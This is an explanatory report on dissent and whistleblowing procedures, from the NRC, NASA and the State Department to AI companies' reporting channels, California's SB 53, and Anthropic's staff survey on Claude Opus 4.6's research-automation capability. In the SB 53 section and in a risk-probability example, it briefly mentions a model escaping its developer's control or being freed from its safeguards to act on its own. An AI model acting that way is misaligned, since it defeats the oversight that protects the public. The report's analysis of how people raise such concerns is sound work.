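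The study found about five formal reports of reprisal in three years, far fewer than the number of filers who believed they had suffered for objecting. It suggests that people may stay silent because they expect that no one will believe them, that nothing will be done or that they will face further retaliation.

The study concluded that its data did not show that reprisal was widespread or that the agency had a "chilled work environment", in which people across a group hold back concerns. Dave Lochbaum of the Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group, took the opposite view in *NRC's Reprisal Study Reveals Safety Agency Has a Chilled Work Environment* (2018). The surveys fit a conclusion between these two. Most staff felt safe, but the minority who used the procedures had worse experiences, and everybody else had to judge the risk from stories about them.

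### How often did the regulator change its position?

The NRC doesn't appear to have published a count of how often a Differing Professional Opinion changed its position, but some panels have agreed with the dissenter. After the Columbia nuclear plant in Washington State made an illegal shipment, an NRC employee argued that the agency should not have accepted the plant's review of how far the problem extended. The *Columbia Generating Station White Finding DPO Panel Report* (2018) found this point substantiated and said the panel could not understand the agency's reasoning.

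A correct objection can also come too late. *NRC's Decision Making* (Lochbaum, 2017) describes an emergency diesel generator that exploded during a test at the Palo Verde plant in Arizona. The licence allowed the reactor to run for up to 10 days with one generator unavailable, and the owner asked to extend this to 21 days and later to 62. The NRC agreed. Some of its staff filed Differing Professional Opinions, and the panel that reviewed them found gaps in the basis for the approval. But a panel that used its full 75 business days would have reported after the 62 days had passed.

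In *Differing Views Program Improvement Project*, Harrison (2018) reviewed both procedures for the agency and interviewed its senior managers. They largely agreed that they would keep the procedures even if no objection ever changed a decision, because they valued giving staff a formal way to express a view and get a response. That is a reasonable aim for an employer, but an engineer who thinks a reactor is unsafe wants it fixed. If she gets only a polite reply, her colleagues may decide that raising concerns is pointless.

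Recording dissent can keep decision-makers informed even when it doesn't change their decision. Recently, NRC staff proposed changes to reactor inspections, including the rule for deciding which findings are more than minor, and someone filed a non-concurrence about that rule. The staff told the commissioners about the objection in their paper, whereas a manager's summary could easily have left it out. The commissioners approved the changes anyway, in NRC's *Staff Requirements* (2026).

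### From six months to four weeks

In March 2026 the agency cut its deadlines for handling objections. Nuclear News' *NRC rolls out changes to Differing Views Program* (2026) reports that non-concurrences had taken 59 business days and should now take 11 to 15. The target for a Differing Professional Opinion fell from 135 business days to between 11 and 21. A new screening tool ranks each objection by its importance for safety, and staff assigned to a case work on nothing else until they finish it.

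The agency was too slow to answer dissent. Harrison had confirmed this from its tracking data, and the Nuclear Innovation Alliance's *Report on Improving NRC Organizational Culture* (2025) had called for faster answers and for responses that match an issue's importance for safety. Palo Verde suggests that a faster answer can also protect the public better. In two trials of the new non-concurrence process, the agency took an average of only 7.5 business days.

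Two trials can show that a process is fast, but not that it catches the same errors. A panel once had 75 business days for its report, but the whole process can now take at most 21. The screening tool could also make a mistake that the review would have corrected, because the dissenter's objection may be that managers have underestimated an issue's importance. Mike King, the agency's top staff official, says the reviews will be as thorough as before, but it is too early to check.

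The reform also came while the government was pressing the NRC to move faster. A 2024 law required the agency to keep the effect of dissent on schedules in proportion to safety. Then a 2025 presidential order, as quoted by the NRC, described the agency's mission as including "facilitating nuclear power while ensuring reactor safety". NRC engineers now work under two goals that can conflict, so their position is more like that of evaluators at an AI company.

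### Challenger and Columbia

NASA's reforms followed two accidents in which engineers had raised doubts. On the evening before Challenger's launch in January 1986, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which built the shuttle's booster rockets, advised NASA in a call not to launch below 53°F (12°C). They feared that cold would stop the O-rings, the rubber seals in the rocket joints, from closing properly. NASA managers challenged the advice. During a private break in the call, a Thiokol executive told the head of engineering to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. Thiokol's managers then reversed the recommendation without giving the engineers a vote. The shuttle broke apart the next day, and all seven astronauts died.

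The presidential commission on the Challenger accident, chaired by William Rogers, found that the officials who made the final launch decision did not know Thiokol had originally advised against launching. The engineers had objected clearly, but managers below those officials did not pass the objection on. Roger Boisjoly, one of the engineers, testified that they were expected to prove the launch was unsafe, when a launch review normally required proof that it was safe.

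This reversal matters most when the evidence is incomplete. An evaluator who puts the chance of danger at 30% can't prove that a model is dangerous or that it is safe. A company that releases models unless somebody proves danger would launch this one, while a company that waits for somebody to show safety would hold it back. A company should therefore settle who has to prove what before anyone sees the evaluation results.

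NASA engineers again bore the burden of proof in 2003. A piece of insulating foam hit Columbia's left wing during launch on 16 January, and engineers wanted military cameras or satellites to photograph the wing. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board later counted three requests for images, which managers did not pursue. The board found that the engineers had to show the images were necessary, which they could hardly do without seeing the damage. The manager who halted the effort was also responsible for preparing a later launch, which a serious finding about foam could have delayed. Rodney Rocha, a NASA engineer, wrote an email calling the refusal close to irresponsible, but he did not send it because he didn't want to bypass his superiors. Columbia broke up on its return on 1 February, killing all seven astronauts.

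### How a fault becomes normal

The sociologist Diane Vaughan had already offered an explanation for such decisions in *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996). Under the original design, hot gas should never have damaged the O-rings, but it did on the shuttle's second flight, in 1981. Engineers studied the damage, concluded that the joint had enough margin, and accepted it. Each later flight that returned safely with damaged seals made flying with such damage look more acceptable. Vaughan called this the "normalisation of deviance", in which people come to treat a departure from their own standard as normal because nothing bad has followed.

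Vaughan found that managers had mostly followed NASA's procedures, and that these procedures had led them to treat each anomaly as an acceptable risk. She rejected the popular account that managers knowingly broke the rules to meet a schedule. An investigator looking for violations might therefore have found little to report. The board that investigated the loss of Columbia saw the same pattern. Foam had fallen off on most flights for which NASA had pictures, and managers had come to regard it as a maintenance problem.

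Safe flights were much weaker evidence of the shuttle's safety than they seemed. Suppose an engineer thought it equally likely that the risk of disaster on each flight was 1 in 25 or 1 in 1,000. After 24 safe flights, the number the shuttle fleet had made before Challenger's last launch, she should still have thought there was a 28% chance that the risk was 1 in 25.

An AI company could make the same mistake with its alert threshold. If it releases the model that solved nine hacking tasks and nothing goes wrong, a score of eleven on the next model may look like a small change. The team can guard against this by comparing each score with the original threshold as well as the previous model's score, and by asking what evidence, apart from the lack of a disaster, would justify a higher limit.

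### NASA's second chain of command

The Columbia board recommended an engineering authority that would own the technical requirements and approve any exception to them. NASA headquarters would fund it directly, and it would have no responsibility for cost or schedule. NASA created one and later redesigned it. Senior engineers at each NASA centre now hold this authority, and the projects they check do not fund their role. A separate line of safety officials has similar powers.

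NASA's project management rules also include a dissent procedure. Someone who disagrees with a decision can support it anyway or ask for a formal review. In a review, the two sides write a joint paper that lists the facts they agree on and each side's position, reasons and recommendation. They take it to the next level of management, and a dispute can go as high as NASA's administrator. If time is short, they can present the case orally and write it up afterwards. The joint paper is a good idea for a safety team because it makes it harder for one manager to leave out or weaken the other side's case when summarising the dispute.

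The reformed system had a prominent test in 2006. NASA's chief engineer, Christopher Scolese, and its head of safety, Bryan O'Connor, declined to endorse the launch of the shuttle Discovery because foam might again break off its fuel tank, and they put their objections in writing. Michael Griffin, the administrator, decided to launch, arguing that the crew could shelter at the International Space Station if the shuttle was damaged, so the main risk was to the vehicle. Scolese and O'Connor accepted this and did not appeal. Discovery flew in July and returned safely.

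Unlike in the Challenger case, the person who made the decision knew about the objections and gave reasons for overruling them. The safe return doesn't prove him right, since even risky flights usually succeed. The case also involved two of the most senior people at NASA, so it is weak evidence of whether a junior engineer would get the same hearing.

Nobody seems to know how well the procedure works for everyone else. Harrison reports that when consultants compared dissent procedures for the nuclear regulator in 2013, they found that NASA measured its own only through questions in safety culture surveys. More recent evidence is mixed. In 2024 NASA brought Boeing's Starliner capsule back from the space station empty, although Boeing believed it was safe for the two astronauts who had flown up in it. This suggests doubts could prevail over a contractor's confidence. But in February 2026, after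 an investigation of the mission, administrator Jared Isaacman said the mission's failures of leadership and decision-making troubled him more than the faulty hardware.

### The State Department's Dissent Channel

The State Department set up its Dissent Channel in 1971, during the Vietnam War. American staff can use it to challenge foreign policy when normal routes have failed, and the rules forbid reprisals. Staff send a message to the Policy Planning Staff, a small group that advises the Secretary of State. That group confirms receipt within two working days, passes the message to the Secretary and other senior officials, and normally sends a substantive reply within 30 to 60 working days.

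The historian Hannah Gurman argues that the State Department built its Dissent Channel partly to contain dissent and discourage leaks. Press reports usually put its use at a handful of messages a year. Most messages stay confidential, so nobody can calculate how often they succeed, but the famous ones mostly failed.

| Year | What the dissenters wanted | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| 1971 | 20 Americans in Dacca wanted the US to condemn Pakistan's killings in what is now Bangladesh | The policy continued, and the department recalled Archer Blood, the head of the consulate |
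| 2016 | 51 diplomats wanted military strikes against Syria's government | The message leaked, and President Obama did not order the strikes |
| 2017 | About 1,000 staff opposed President Trump's ban on travel from seven mainly Muslim countries | The message leaked, and the White House defended the ban until courts blocked it |
| 2021 | 23 staff at the Kabul embassy warned that Afghanistan's government could fall quickly and wanted a faster evacuation | The government announced flights for Afghan allies the next day, probably too soon for the message to be the reason |

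This list overstates the failure rate, because newspapers are unlikely to report a message that quietly changes a minor policy. The channel also has a harder task than the nuclear regulator's. Engineers can check whether a generator meets its licence, but there is no equivalent test of whether bombing Syria would have been wise.

Dissenters who expect a polite refusal also have a reason to leak to the press, which gives leaders who expect leaks a reason to treat dissenters as opponents. In 2017 the president's press secretary said that diplomats who objected to the travel ban should "get with the program" or go. Making every message public would not solve this, because some people will be frank only in private. As a compromise, the nuclear regulator lets dissenters ask for publication at the end of the case.

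### Which features went with being heard?

The three procedures differ most in who examines an objection.

| | Who examines the objection | Who answers it |
|---|---|---|
| NRC, Differing Professional Opinion | A panel from outside the dispute | The head of the office under challenge, then a higher official on appeal |
| NASA, dissenting opinion | The next level of management, with both sides present | The same managers, then their superiors up to the administrator |
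| State Department, Dissent Channel | The Policy Planning Staff, which consults the offices responsible | The Policy Planning Staff |

Requiring agencies to answer dissenters seems to help. The engineers who asked for pictures of Columbia never got a technical reason for the refusal, while Griffin had to explain himself in 2006. A written record helps too, because Thiokol's advice never reached the officials who launched Challenger. But these features are not enough, since the State Department offers both and its best-known dissenters still had little influence.

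The nuclear regulator's two dissent procedures allow a rough comparison of what independent review adds. Both produce a written record and a response, but a non-concurrence goes through the managers who are approving the document, while a Differing Professional Opinion goes to an outside panel. Seven of nine people who used the panel felt that the agency had fully considered their views, compared with 32% of those who filed non-concurrences. The surveys were small and one left out former staff, so the gap could have other explanations. The surveys also didn't measure whether the dissenters were right.

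The evidence that someone other than the person challenged should rule on an objection comes mainly from accidents. Before both shuttle disasters, managers who had a launch schedule to keep judged the objections, much as Boeing managers supervised the employees who certified its aircraft. But investigators study accidents far more closely than ordinary launches, and the same arrangement may have produced many sound decisions that nobody examined. All of this evidence comes from a few cases rather than from experiments.

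### Would the same rules work in an AI company?

An AI company is more like NASA than like the nuclear regulator, because it judges the safety of something it is building itself. Unlike all three agencies, it is privately owned. Its evaluators and their managers may all hold shares, whereas the regulator's staff don't lose money when a plant stays shut. The public can request the regulator's dissent files under freedom-of-information law, but a company can keep its files private unless a court or a regulator demands them.

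AI release decisions also come faster. The regulator's old target of 135 business days, or 189 calendar days, is much longer than the estimated 110 days between major AI models. Even the new limit of 21 business days would be too slow for an evaluator who gets an odd result on the Thursday before a Tuesday launch. A company could have someone outside the launch team give a short written answer before release. A panel would then examine the issue fully and could recommend restricting or withdrawing the model. This works only if the company can undo the release, which it can't do once it has published the model's weights, the numbers that let anyone run it.

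A panel at an AI company would also have less to check an objection against. At Palo Verde, the licence set a 10-day limit that everyone could read. An AI company writes its own alert threshold and can change it, so the panel would often have to judge how strong the evidence is instead of whether the company met a standard.

Finally, dissenters at these agencies can appeal elsewhere. An engineer whose safety concern is rejected at the nuclear regulator can still take it to the inspector general or to Congress, and the regulator can order a plant to shut down. No American regulator licenses advanced AI models or inspects their developers in a comparable way. If an AI company's internal review wrongly rejects an objection, there may be nobody outside the company with both the information and the power to correct the mistake before launch.

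## What channels do AI companies offer, and what does the law protect?

An evaluator whose manager has dismissed her concern has no American AI regulator to appeal to, so she depends mostly on channels her own company designed. In October 2024, OpenAI became the first leading AI company to publish the rules of its channel, and Anthropic followed in December 2025. Since January 2026, a California law has protected some staff who report dangers from AI.

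### The exit agreements and the letter of 2024

These channels became a public issue because of exit agreements that put departing OpenAI employees' equity at risk. According to Vox's report of May 2024, the agreements barred former staff from criticising the company for life, and even from acknowledging that the agreement existed. In July, PYMNTS's *OpenAI Whistleblowers* relayed a Washington Post report that whistleblowers had complained to the SEC, the US securities regulator. They alleged that OpenAI's agreements had made employees waive their right to whistleblower rewards and could have penalised those who took concerns to federal regulators. According to Transformer's *Can AI embrace whistleblowing?* (December 2025), OpenAI insisted it had never tried to bar such reports. The company published its policy a few months after the complaint.

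Other companies have used similar terms. Anthropic acknowledged in July 2024 that some of its severance agreements had included a promise not to disparage the company, and said it would not enforce the promise against people who raised safety concerns. Meta, however, enforced a contract clause that stopped Sarah Wynn-Williams, Facebook's former director of public policy, from promoting a critical book she had published. Transformer reports that, on stage in London in late 2025, she stayed silent whenever the conversation turned to Facebook.

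The "Right to Warn" letter of June 2024 asked AI companies to accept four principles. It argued that ordinary whistleblower protection was insufficient because it focuses on illegal activity, while many of the risks that worried the signatories were not yet regulated. The table compares the letter's requests with what two companies had put in writing by 2026.

| What the signatories asked for | Anthropic's scaling policy | OpenAI |
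|---|---|---|
| No agreements that bar criticism about risks | No non-disparagement terms that could discourage people from publicly raising safety concerns | Said in 2024 that it would not enforce its old terms |
| An anonymous route to the board, regulators and an independent expert body | Anonymous reports of broken rules, with quarterly updates to the board | Anonymous reports to its Compliance team, which may involve a board committee; staff may go to regulators at any time |
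| Freedom to criticise in public while protecting trade secrets | Nothing beyond the promise in the first row | Trade secrets stay confidential; no general promise about public criticism |
| No retaliation for publishing confidential information about risks after other routes have failed | No promise | Only where EU law protects it |

The companies have made the most progress on exit agreements. Anthropic promises that anyone it offers a non-disparagement clause may reveal that the clause exists. OpenAI's old agreements forbade such disclosure.

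The fourth request is the hardest for a company to accept. OpenAI (2026) justifies its continued ban on revealing trade secrets partly on national security grounds. That is a serious argument, since a document that shows how safeguards work may also show how to get round them. But the ban leaves an employee with few options if the company has heard her concern and done nothing and no outside authority can act.

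### Following one report through Anthropic

Suppose the test in the invented case had measured how much a model could help someone make a biological weapon, and Anthropic's next risk report included the official score of three but not the nine. Anthropic's policy requires risk reports to include evaluation results for each model they cover, so the evaluator could argue that the omission breaks the policy.

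If she is unsure whether something is a violation, she can ask informally, an option Anthropic added when it updated its noncompliance policy in February 2026. An informal question does not start an investigation, so she can check her reading of the rule without accusing anyone.

If she complains formally, she can send an email or use an anonymous hotline. Her complaint goes to the Responsible Scaling Officer unless she chooses another recipient, and the alternatives include at least one executive who does not report to him. She has good reason to choose an alternative, because the officer and the chief executive approved the risk report she is complaining about.

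If her complaint concerns the officer's own conduct, at least one recipient must be a board member. In the version of the policy Anthropic published in December 2025, such reports went to the company's president, according to *Anthropic Publishes Their (Partial) Whistleblowing Policy* (2025) by the AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI), a non-profit project that supports AI company insiders. The president, Daniela Amodei, also sat on the board, and she is a co-founder of the company and the chief executive's sister. A board seat therefore doesn't guarantee that the recipient is independent of management.

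Anthropic must then investigate promptly and correct what it confirms. The board hears about every report at least once a quarter, including those the company could not substantiate, which makes it harder for an executive to hide one. If Anthropic confirms a violation involving a material safety risk, it must tell the board promptly and may tell the public. But the scaling policy sets no deadline in days and does not commit Anthropic to explaining the outcome to the person who reported.

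Anthropic's own review in October 2024 gives an idea of what breaches look like. It found four shortfalls:

- The latest round of tests finished three days late.
- Staff had replaced placeholder tasks in one test without updating the policy.
- Some tests lacked basic techniques for drawing out a model's full ability.
- Tests in one area were not designed to establish the safety margin that the policy required.

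Anthropic judged that none of these posed more than minimal risk. The first is a clear breach but hardly dangerous. The third is close to the evaluator's concern, because a weak test makes a model look safer than it is. Staff can therefore use a channel for reporting broken rules to raise a serious technical problem, but only if a rule covers it.

Now suppose the risk report had included both scores and concluded that the risk was acceptable. The evaluator thinks this is wrong, but nobody has broken a rule, so the noncompliance channel doesn't cover her objection. The outside review that Anthropic commissions about once a year doesn't cover it either, because it assesses whether the company followed its procedures, not whether its decisions were right. She can instead comment on the draft report through a separate process, described in the next section.

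### OpenAI's two tracks

The AI safety entry in OpenAI's *Raising Concerns Policy* (2024) likewise covered only violations of laws, regulations or company policies. OpenAI's *Raising Concerns Policy* (2026), which replaced it in January, adds a category called "AI Safety Concerns", which includes any good-faith concern that the company's technology could harm customers, other people or society. Only one of its seven examples, noncompliance with OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, is plainly a broken rule. The others include weak safeguards against known risks and gaps in testing.

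Staff can use the same anonymous Integrity Line for both kinds of report, but the company handles them differently.

| | Misconduct | AI safety concern |
|---|---|---|
| What the company tries to find out | Whether someone broke a law or policy | Whether the right people are deciding with enough information |
| Who looks into it | An investigation team, after a check for conflicts of interest | The Compliance team, with experts on the subject |
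| Timing | Acknowledgement within 2 business days and an update within 30 days, with some exceptions | No deadline, but Compliance says when the review is over |
| Possible results | Discipline or a change of policy | No further action, or referral to senior leaders, the Safety Advisory Group or a board committee |

If OpenAI had made the model that solved nine tasks, the evaluator could report that the summary for leadership left out the score. Compliance would ask an expert and learn that the leaders had decided without important information, and it could then take the matter to the Safety Advisory Group. The policy fits this problem well. But if the leaders had read her note and still chose to release the model, Compliance could conclude that the right people had made an informed decision and close the review. This track therefore offers little to someone who thinks that informed leaders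 judged badly.

OpenAI has a reasonable case for limiting the review. A compliance officer isn't qualified to decide what a hacking score means, and a company can't reopen every decision that somebody dislikes. The nuclear regulator dealt with the same problem by appointing a panel of qualified people from outside the dispute. OpenAI's policy has no equivalent, and AIWI found no way for staff to appeal. AIWI also couldn't tell whether the experts who advise Compliance come from inside the company. If only five people at OpenAI understand the hacking test, the expert could easily be the manager who wrote the summary. OpenAI mentions conflict-of-interest checks only under misconduct.

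The right track for a report can also depend on whether a violation was deliberate, which the person making the report often can't know. OpenAI treats a deliberate violation of its AI policies as misconduct, but it lists noncompliance with the Preparedness Framework as a safety concern. If somebody skipped a required assessment by mistake, the report may therefore go to the track with no deadlines.

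OpenAI bans retaliation, including subtle forms such as isolating someone, but its definition excludes "honest feedback or performance management". A manager who resents a report could present retaliation as either. The nuclear regulator's inspector general ran into this problem when he confirmed that some objectors' ratings had fallen but could not establish why. AIWI warns in *OpenAI Expands Their Raising Concerns Policy* (2026) that staff generally cannot enforce a company policy's promises in court unless the company explicitly says they can. Most American technology workers' contracts let the employer dismiss them at any time, so their protection depends largely on the law.

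### Why did two groups of graders disagree?

Anthropic scored far higher than OpenAI on "speak-up culture" in the most detailed grading of AI companies' safety frameworks. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), Stelling, Murray and colleagues graded 12 companies for the non-profit SaferAI on 65 weighted criteria, including this one. One researcher scored the governance criteria and two others reviewed the scores. A company got 0% on a criterion if it did not mention the subject and 100% if it met the highest possible standard. Commitments worded as "we may" earned less than those worded as "we will".

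| Company | Score for speak-up culture | What its framework offered |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 90% | Anonymous reports, protection from retaliation, a route to the board and limits on non-disparagement terms |
| G42 | 90% | Anonymous reports of noncompliance and a promise to address them promptly |
| Microsoft | 75% | Existing company channels with anonymity and protection from retaliation |
| xAI | 75% | Whistleblower protection, including for reports of imminent threats to government agencies |
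| OpenAI | 25% | A whistleblower policy, but no promise against retaliation |

The other seven companies, including Google DeepMind and Meta, seem to have scored 10% or lower. SaferAI had helped G42, an AI company in the United Arab Emirates, write its framework, which is a reason to treat G42's score with some caution.

AIWI reached nearly the opposite conclusion about the two leaders. It compared OpenAI's 2024 policy with the EU's whistleblowing rules and principles from Transparency International, an anti-corruption organisation, and had whistleblowing specialists review the work. It then made a preliminary check of the 2026 version and found that OpenAI had significantly or partly addressed 8 of AIWI's 13 recommendations. It called the new policy the most comprehensive from any leading AI company.

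Both assessments can be right because they cover different documents. Stelling and colleagues read only the safety frameworks, but OpenAI bans retaliation in a separate policy, which AIWI read. AIWI considers Anthropic's policy only partial because it covers breaches of the scaling policy but not other wrongdoing. Anthropic says it has further policies that cover other wrongdoing, but it had not published them at the time.

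Neither assessment shows what happens to people who use the channels. A company's practice can also differ from its written commitments. xAI scored 75% here, but Stelling and colleagues note that it released Grok 4 without the usual safety documentation, even though it had promised in its framework to share evaluation results. AIWI wants companies to publish how many reports they receive, how many are anonymous and how many lead to retaliation. No AI company had committed to this by December 2025, though Anthropic had informally shared some information about the use of its channel.

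Outsiders know even less about the other companies. In January 2026, AIWI listed xAI, Google DeepMind and Meta among those that had not published a whistleblowing policy. Transformer asked Meta and Google's parent, Alphabet, whether they would publish one, and neither answered. One company, which AIWI declined to name, had sent AIWI a legal demand to stop campaigning for companies to publish their policies.

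Unpublished policies may still be good. In the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Whistleblowing policies* (2025), part of a survey of AI companies, four companies said they protect people who report in good faith or with reasonable cause, even if they are not certain of a violation. The institute also asked, rightly, whether policies cover credible safety concerns even when no rule has been broken. But the companies were describing their own policies, and someone deciding whether to take a job at one may be unable to check the answers.

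### Are most disagreements really about judgement?

Most of these channels were built for reporting broken rules. That is a serious weakness only if safety staff mostly disagree about other things. Nobody has published figures on this, but there are good reasons to expect it. Companies describe their main safety decisions as judgements, and six of the seven examples of safety concerns that OpenAI listed don't depend on a broken rule.

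However, a dispute about judgement often includes a smaller one about procedure. An evaluator who thinks the model is too dangerous may also notice that the report left out a score or that a required approval is missing. She can report that through a channel for broken rules, and any delay may give her colleagues time to take the larger worry seriously. But the company can add the missing score and release the model the same day.

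xAI's framework shows how looser rules can turn a violation into a mere disagreement. In the draft that xAI published in February 2025, it committed to having outside experts test its safeguards. Stelling and colleagues found no such commitment in the version of that August, and in many places xAI had replaced "would" with "may". An employee who saw that no outsider had tested the safeguards could have reported a breach under the first version but not under the second. xAI's promise to protect people who report noncompliance is worth less if there is less to comply with.

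### What California's law adds

*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), requested by California's governor, identified the same gap in the law. Many whistleblower protections cover only reports of lawbreaking. A company that released a model without following its own safety policy might endanger the public without breaking any law, so an employee who reported it might have no protection.

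California's SB 53, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2025, requires large AI developers to publish a safety framework and comply with it. Skipping a promised step can therefore now be illegal. The law also protects certain employees who report a "specific and substantial danger" to public health or safety from a catastrophic risk, even if nobody has broken a rule.

The second protection has strict limits:

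- **Who it covers.** The employee's job must include assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. Contractors are outside the definition.
- **Which dangers.** There must be a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The model must also do one of a few things, such as give expert help with a biological weapon, carry out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or escape its developer's control.
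- **Who can receive the report.** She can tell the state's attorney general, a federal authority, a manager with authority over her, or a colleague in a similar safety role who has authority to investigate or fix the problem. Journalists are not on the list.

The first two limits are stricter than in SB 1047, the bill Newsom vetoed in 2024, which Transformer notes had a broader definition of employees and a lower threshold for what they could disclose. An engineer on the product team who sees the danger may therefore have no protection under the new law, though an older California law protects any employee who reports a suspected legal violation to a manager or the government.

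Developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue must also run an anonymous internal channel for these reports. They must send monthly updates to the person who made the report, and share reports and responses with their officers and directors every quarter, leaving out any who are accused in the report. AIWI found no mention in OpenAI's 2026 policy of monthly updates, quarterly reports to directors or a separate route for complaints about senior leaders. OpenAI may do all of this in practice, but staff can't tell from the policy. OpenAI does open its anonymous line to everyone who works for it, which goes further than the law requires.

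The law's rule about proof may help more than any of this. An employee who sues has to show that her report probably contributed to her dismissal. The company must then prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have dismissed her anyway for legitimate reasons. In a case as unclear as those at the nuclear regulator, the doubt would count against the company once she had shown a probable link.

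### Two reports by the same evaluator

Suppose the evaluator works in San Francisco for a large developer. The framework the company published to comply with SB 53 requires a further assessment when a model reaches the alert threshold. The model solves nine tasks, and her manager skips the assessment to keep the launch date. She tells the head of safety and loses her job a month later.

The law protects her because assessing this kind of risk is her job, she had reasonable cause to think the company had failed to comply with its own framework, and the head of safety had the authority to investigate. It would protect her even if her belief was wrong, as long as it was reasonable. SB 53 would not protect her if she had sent the test results to a newspaper.

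It matters which document the manager ignored, because Anthropic deals with SB 53 in a separate compliance framework, published in December 2025. A breach of its Responsible Scaling Policy is therefore not automatically a breach of California law. According to AIWI, Anthropic considers internal reports of breaches of the policy legally protected, but was still trying to establish the legal basis.

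In the second case, the company carries out every step. The leaders read both scores and her estimate of 30%, and release the model anyway. She tells the head of safety that this is reckless, and again loses her job.

She can no longer point to a broken rule, so she needs to show reasonable cause to believe that the release created a specific and substantial danger. A 30% chance that the model has reached a capability level is not enough by itself. Suppose she also thinks there is a 10% chance that someone gets past a dangerous model's safeguards and lets it act on its own, and a 5% chance that the resulting attack does more than $1 billion in damage. Multiplying the three probabilities gives a risk of 0.15%. Many people would call that unacceptable for a single product launch, but SB 53 sets no probability threshold for a "material" risk, and no court appears to have decided the question.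 If she expected criminals to direct the attacks, the risk might not count, because the law's cyberattack category covers only attacks carried out without meaningful human oversight.

She therefore knows fairly well whether the law would protect her for reporting the skipped assessment, but she can't know in advance whether it would protect her for telling the head of safety that the decision was reckless.

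### Protection outside California

European law may give a safety evaluator more protection. The EU's 2019 whistleblowing directive protects people who report breaches of many EU laws, and since August 2026 it has also applied to breaches of the AI Act. That act requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to assess and mitigate systemic risks. An evaluator in the EU who reasonably believes that the safeguards are inadequate may therefore be able to report her judgement as a suspected breach of the act, though no court has tested this argument yet.

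The directive also covers more people than SB 53. OpenAI explains to its European staff that the directive extends to former employees, job applicants, contractors and shareholders. It can protect someone who goes to the press only in limited circumstances, such as when she has already reported the problem and the authorities did not act in time, or when she reasonably believes that the public is in imminent danger. The EU launched a secure online tool for reports about AI in November 2025.

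Google DeepMind is based in London, where a 1998 British law protects workers who speak up when they reasonably believe that someone's health or safety is likely to be in danger and that speaking up is in the public interest. They don't have to show that anyone broke the law. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, puts safety duties on AI developers but does not appear to give their staff new protection. The state's general whistleblower law already covers reports of a substantial and specific danger to the public.

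There is no federal whistleblower law specifically for AI workers. Senator Chuck Grassley introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act in May 2025 with some support from both parties. It would protect employees and contractors who report violations of federal law or a substantial and specific danger to public safety, public health or national security. Iskander Haykel of Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, told Transformer that a law framed around public health might not clearly cover less familiar risks, such as AI that is unusually good at persuasion. Congress had not passed the bill as of January 2026, according to AIWI, and does not seem to have passed it since.

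### Should she report inside the company first?

Existing federal laws can help employees who report a safety problem if it also involves something those laws cover, such as a company misleading its investors. But the Supreme Court ruled in 2018 that the Dodd-Frank Act, a financial reform law, protects whistleblowers from retaliation only if they have reported to the SEC. An employee who tells her manager first could be fired before that protection begins.

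AIWI cites two figures that make internal reporting look dangerous. About 75% of people whose reports to the SEC succeeded had first reported inside their company, but they accounted for 95% of the retaliation cases that the SEC documented. Taken at face value, these figures mean that people who reported internally first were about six times as likely to suffer retaliation. The true difference is probably smaller or at least very uncertain, because the two figures describe different groups of people. Part of the gap also exists because a company can't punish an employee for speaking to a regulator if it doesn't know she has done so.

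The National Whistleblower Center, an American non-profit, advises insiders to generally avoid internal channels, especially if company lawyers run them, because those lawyers must act in the company's interest. AIWI recommends seeing an independent lawyer before raising a high-stakes concern. It also runs a service that lets insiders anonymously ask independent technical experts questions without revealing confidential information. An evaluator who isn't sure what a score of nine means could use the service before accusing anyone.

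This advice suits someone who suspects fraud better than someone who doubts a launch decision. An outside authority may take months to respond, and California's attorney general has no team ready to rerun a hacking test. If the launch is days away, an employee who wants to stop it will have to tell someone inside the company, because only people there can act in time.

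## How do AI companies collect and test their own staff's judgement of risk?

Most employees who doubt a model's safety will never use a complaints channel, but their company may still ask for their opinion when it assesses the risk. Companies have more reason to ask now that models solve nearly every task in many tests. Those tests can't measure how much more the models could do, so companies have to rely on people who work with the models every day.

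### A test that could no longer rule anything out

In early 2026 Anthropic had to judge whether Claude Opus 4.6, then its most capable model, could automate AI research. If it could, AI might improve too fast for anyone to keep it safe. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published that February, describes the evidence. The model scored at or near the maximum on most tasks in one internal set of research tasks. On another set it scored 0.613. Anthropic had decided that a score below 0.6 would rule out the possibility that a model was as capable as an entry-level researcher. It based that threshold on the judgement of the person who designed the tests.

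A score above 0.6 means only that the test can no longer rule out that a model can do a researcher's job, so Anthropic needed other evidence. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) found that the company based its conclusion mainly on a survey of 16 of its own technical staff. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Claude Opus 4.6*, responded "Yikes" to this use of a survey, though he thought every other company's system was worse.

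### Sixteen people and one question

The most important question was whether Opus 4.6 could become a "drop-in replacement" for an entry-level Anthropic researcher within three months, given modest improvements to the software around it. Anthropic asked people who maintain its infrastructure as well as researchers, to make the group more representative. Some of what they knew about the model came from using earlier versions.

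Anthropic set the threshold at a probability above 50% and reported that none of the 16 staff members believed the model met it. Staff said that the model couldn't manage a vague, week-long task by itself and didn't know enough about the organisation to set priorities. Their estimates of how much it raised their productivity ranged from 30% to 700%, with a median of 100%.

The first answers to the main question had been less reassuring. Eleven people chose "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)", the lowest option, and five gave other answers. Anthropic sent those five direct messages and later wrote that they had been thinking of an easier or different threshold, or had become more pessimistic about the model's abilities on reflection.

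Anthropic then told METR that one of the five had never directly answered the question. Anthropic had counted the missing answer as a no. So after the follow-up, 15 people had put the chance below 50% and one had not answered.

### Asking only the worried people again

It was reasonable to ask the five what they meant, since some had apparently misread the question. But the other 11 may have misread it too, and nobody seems to have asked them, so the follow-up could reduce the number of alarming answers from five but not increase it.

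Suppose 8 of 16 employees think a model could meet the threshold and 8 don't, but a quarter of each group misread the question and tick the wrong box. The errors cancel out, so the first count is still 8 alarming answers, 6 intended and 2 mistaken. If the company then contacts only those 8 people, it corrects the 2 mistaken alarms but misses the 2 worried employees who ticked the reassuring box by mistake, and the count falls from the correct 8 to 6.

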